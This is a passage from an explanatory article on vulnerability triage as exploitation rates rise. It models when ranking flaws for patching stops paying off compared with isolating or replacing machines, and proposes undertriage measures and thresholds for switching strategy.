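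The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. No owner can patch a backlog of thousands of flaws that fast, so the advice amounts to reducing exposure until only a manageable number need patching within hours.

### What happens as the exploited share rises

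How much exploitation would it take before ranking stopped being useful? Suppose an organisation has 400 machines with 25 open flaws each, 10,000 in total, and can repair 500 a month. It repairs the flaws with the strongest evidence of past or likely exploitation. In the test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, the top 5 per cent of flaws by EPSS score included 40 per cent of those that CISA later listed. Suppose, then, that the 500 repairs, also 5 per cent of the total, catch 40 per cent of the flaws that attackers will use in the coming months.

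An attacker needs only one usable flaw to get into a machine, so the result to watch is how many machines still have at least one:

machines still open = 400 × [1 − (1 − share of flaws still open and exploited)²⁵]

If attackers will use 1 per cent of the flaws, 89 machines are open at the start. The repairs remove 40 of the 100 dangerous flaws, and the remaining 60 leave 56 machines open.

The organisation could spend the same month's effort taking machines off the internet or isolating them. Assume that each machine takes as much work as ten repairs, so the organisation can close off 50, and that it must choose them without knowing which flaws attackers will use.

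| Exploited share | Flaws attackers will use | Machines open at the start | Open after 500 ranked repairs | Open after closing off 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 89 | 56 | 78 |
| 5% | 500 | 289 | 213 | 253 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 398 | 393 | 349 |

At an exploitation rate of 1 per cent, ranking protects 33 machines and closing off protects 11. At 5 per cent, ranking helps more because more of the 500 repairs fix a flaw that matters. It protects 76 machines, while closing off protects 36. A moderate rise in exploitation is therefore a reason to rank more carefully.

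At 20 per cent, ranking protects only five machines, even though the example generously assumes that all 500 repairs fix dangerous flaws. Each machine starts with an average of five flaws that attackers will use, so fixing one or two still leaves it open. Extra staff wouldn't solve this. Even if the organisation repaired all 800 flaws that a ranking with 40 per cent coverage would identify, the other 1,200 would leave about 384 machines open.

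The two approaches break even at an exploited share of roughly 12 per cent, assuming that closing off a machine takes as much work as ten repairs. If it takes as much as five, break-even falls to about 5.5 per cent, and if it takes as much as 20, it rises to between 14 and 15 per cent. The example also counts a closed-off machine as safe, although an intruder already on the network might reach it.

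Many machines have to serve the public, so their owners can't close them off. If attackers use 20 per cent of flaws, patching a machine with 25 flaws means fixing all of them, because nobody can tell which five attackers will use. At that rate, 500 repairs would fully patch only 20 machines. Replacing or rebuilding a machine is better once it takes less effort than 25 repairs. Few machines are that quick to replace, so owners have to budget for the work before they need it.

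All the current measurements are far below 12 per cent, which supports ranking for now. But they are averages over all software, and attackers concentrate on a few kinds. Edge and security devices accounted for 14 per cent of the flaws exploited this year, according to Mascellino. An owner could reasonably keep ranking flaws on its laptops and internal servers while treating its gateways as if they had already passed break-even and exposing as few of them as possible to the internet.

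### Seeing that the triage is failing

An owner learns the worldwide share late, and that figure may not fit its systems, so the owner needs its own measures. The most useful is undertriage, defined here as the proportion of deferred flaws that attackers have since used. In the example, the organisation defers 9,500 flaws a month. Its undertriage rate is 0.6 per cent when attackers use 1 per cent of flaws, 3.2 per cent when they use 5 per cent, and about 7 per cent at break-even.

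The organisation can't wait until the observed rate reaches 7 per cent, because evidence of attacks arrives late. VulnCheck's median of 80 days means that only about half of the flaws attackers will use have been detected in attacks 80 days after publication. An organisation that checks its deferrals at that age should therefore act when the rate reaches about 3.5 per cent. Ordinary software can compare the deferrals with lists of exploited flaws each night. It should use several lists, because the KEV catalogue alone could miss most of the exploited flaws.

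The other thresholds below are matters of judgement, and a hospital might set them lower than a shop would.

| Sign | What to count | When to act | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage rises | Deferred flaws since exploited ÷ all deferred flaws, after 80 days | 3.5% | Move effort from lower-ranked repairs to closing off and replacing machines |
| Attackers get in through a deferred flaw | Confirmed intrusions of this kind | One | Review every deferral made for the same reason, and change the rule after a second within three months |
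| Staff miss three-day deadlines | Urgent fixes finished on time ÷ all that fell due | Below 90% for two months | Cut exposure so that fewer flaws are urgent, or add staff |
| Staff find an intruder before they patch | Intruders found ÷ forensic checks made | Two in three months | Depends on when the intruder got in |

The date of entry matters because faster patching can only keep out intruders who arrive after the patch is released. If an intruder got in earlier, the owner should reduce exposure rather than shorten the patching deadline. In September Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, advised owners of Citrix's NetScaler gateways to look for intruders before installing a patch. An owner who patches without looking will record no intrusions from before the patch and may conclude that there were none.

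The count of missed deadlines should include overdue fixes that nobody has finished, or staff could lower the count by abandoning the hard ones. Unlike the other signs, a run of missed deadlines can occur when the ranking is good but the organisation is too small to follow it.

A manager should decide in advance who can change the rule and what the new rule will be, as hospitals do with crisis plans. One workable rule would be to keep repairing flaws already under attack on any system that others can reach, and to put all remaining resources into reducing exposure, isolating systems and replacing them. To avoid switching back and forth, the organisation could return to the old rule only after undertriage has stayed below 2 per cent for six months.

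Owners can also test their triage rule before an attacker does. They can have testers, or an AI agent under a tester's control, try to break in using only the flaws they have deferred. At the prices in AISI's test, a few attempts a month would cost less than a day of a consultant's time. If an attempt succeeds, the organisation learns what it would have learned from an intrusion, and can change its rule without having lost any data.
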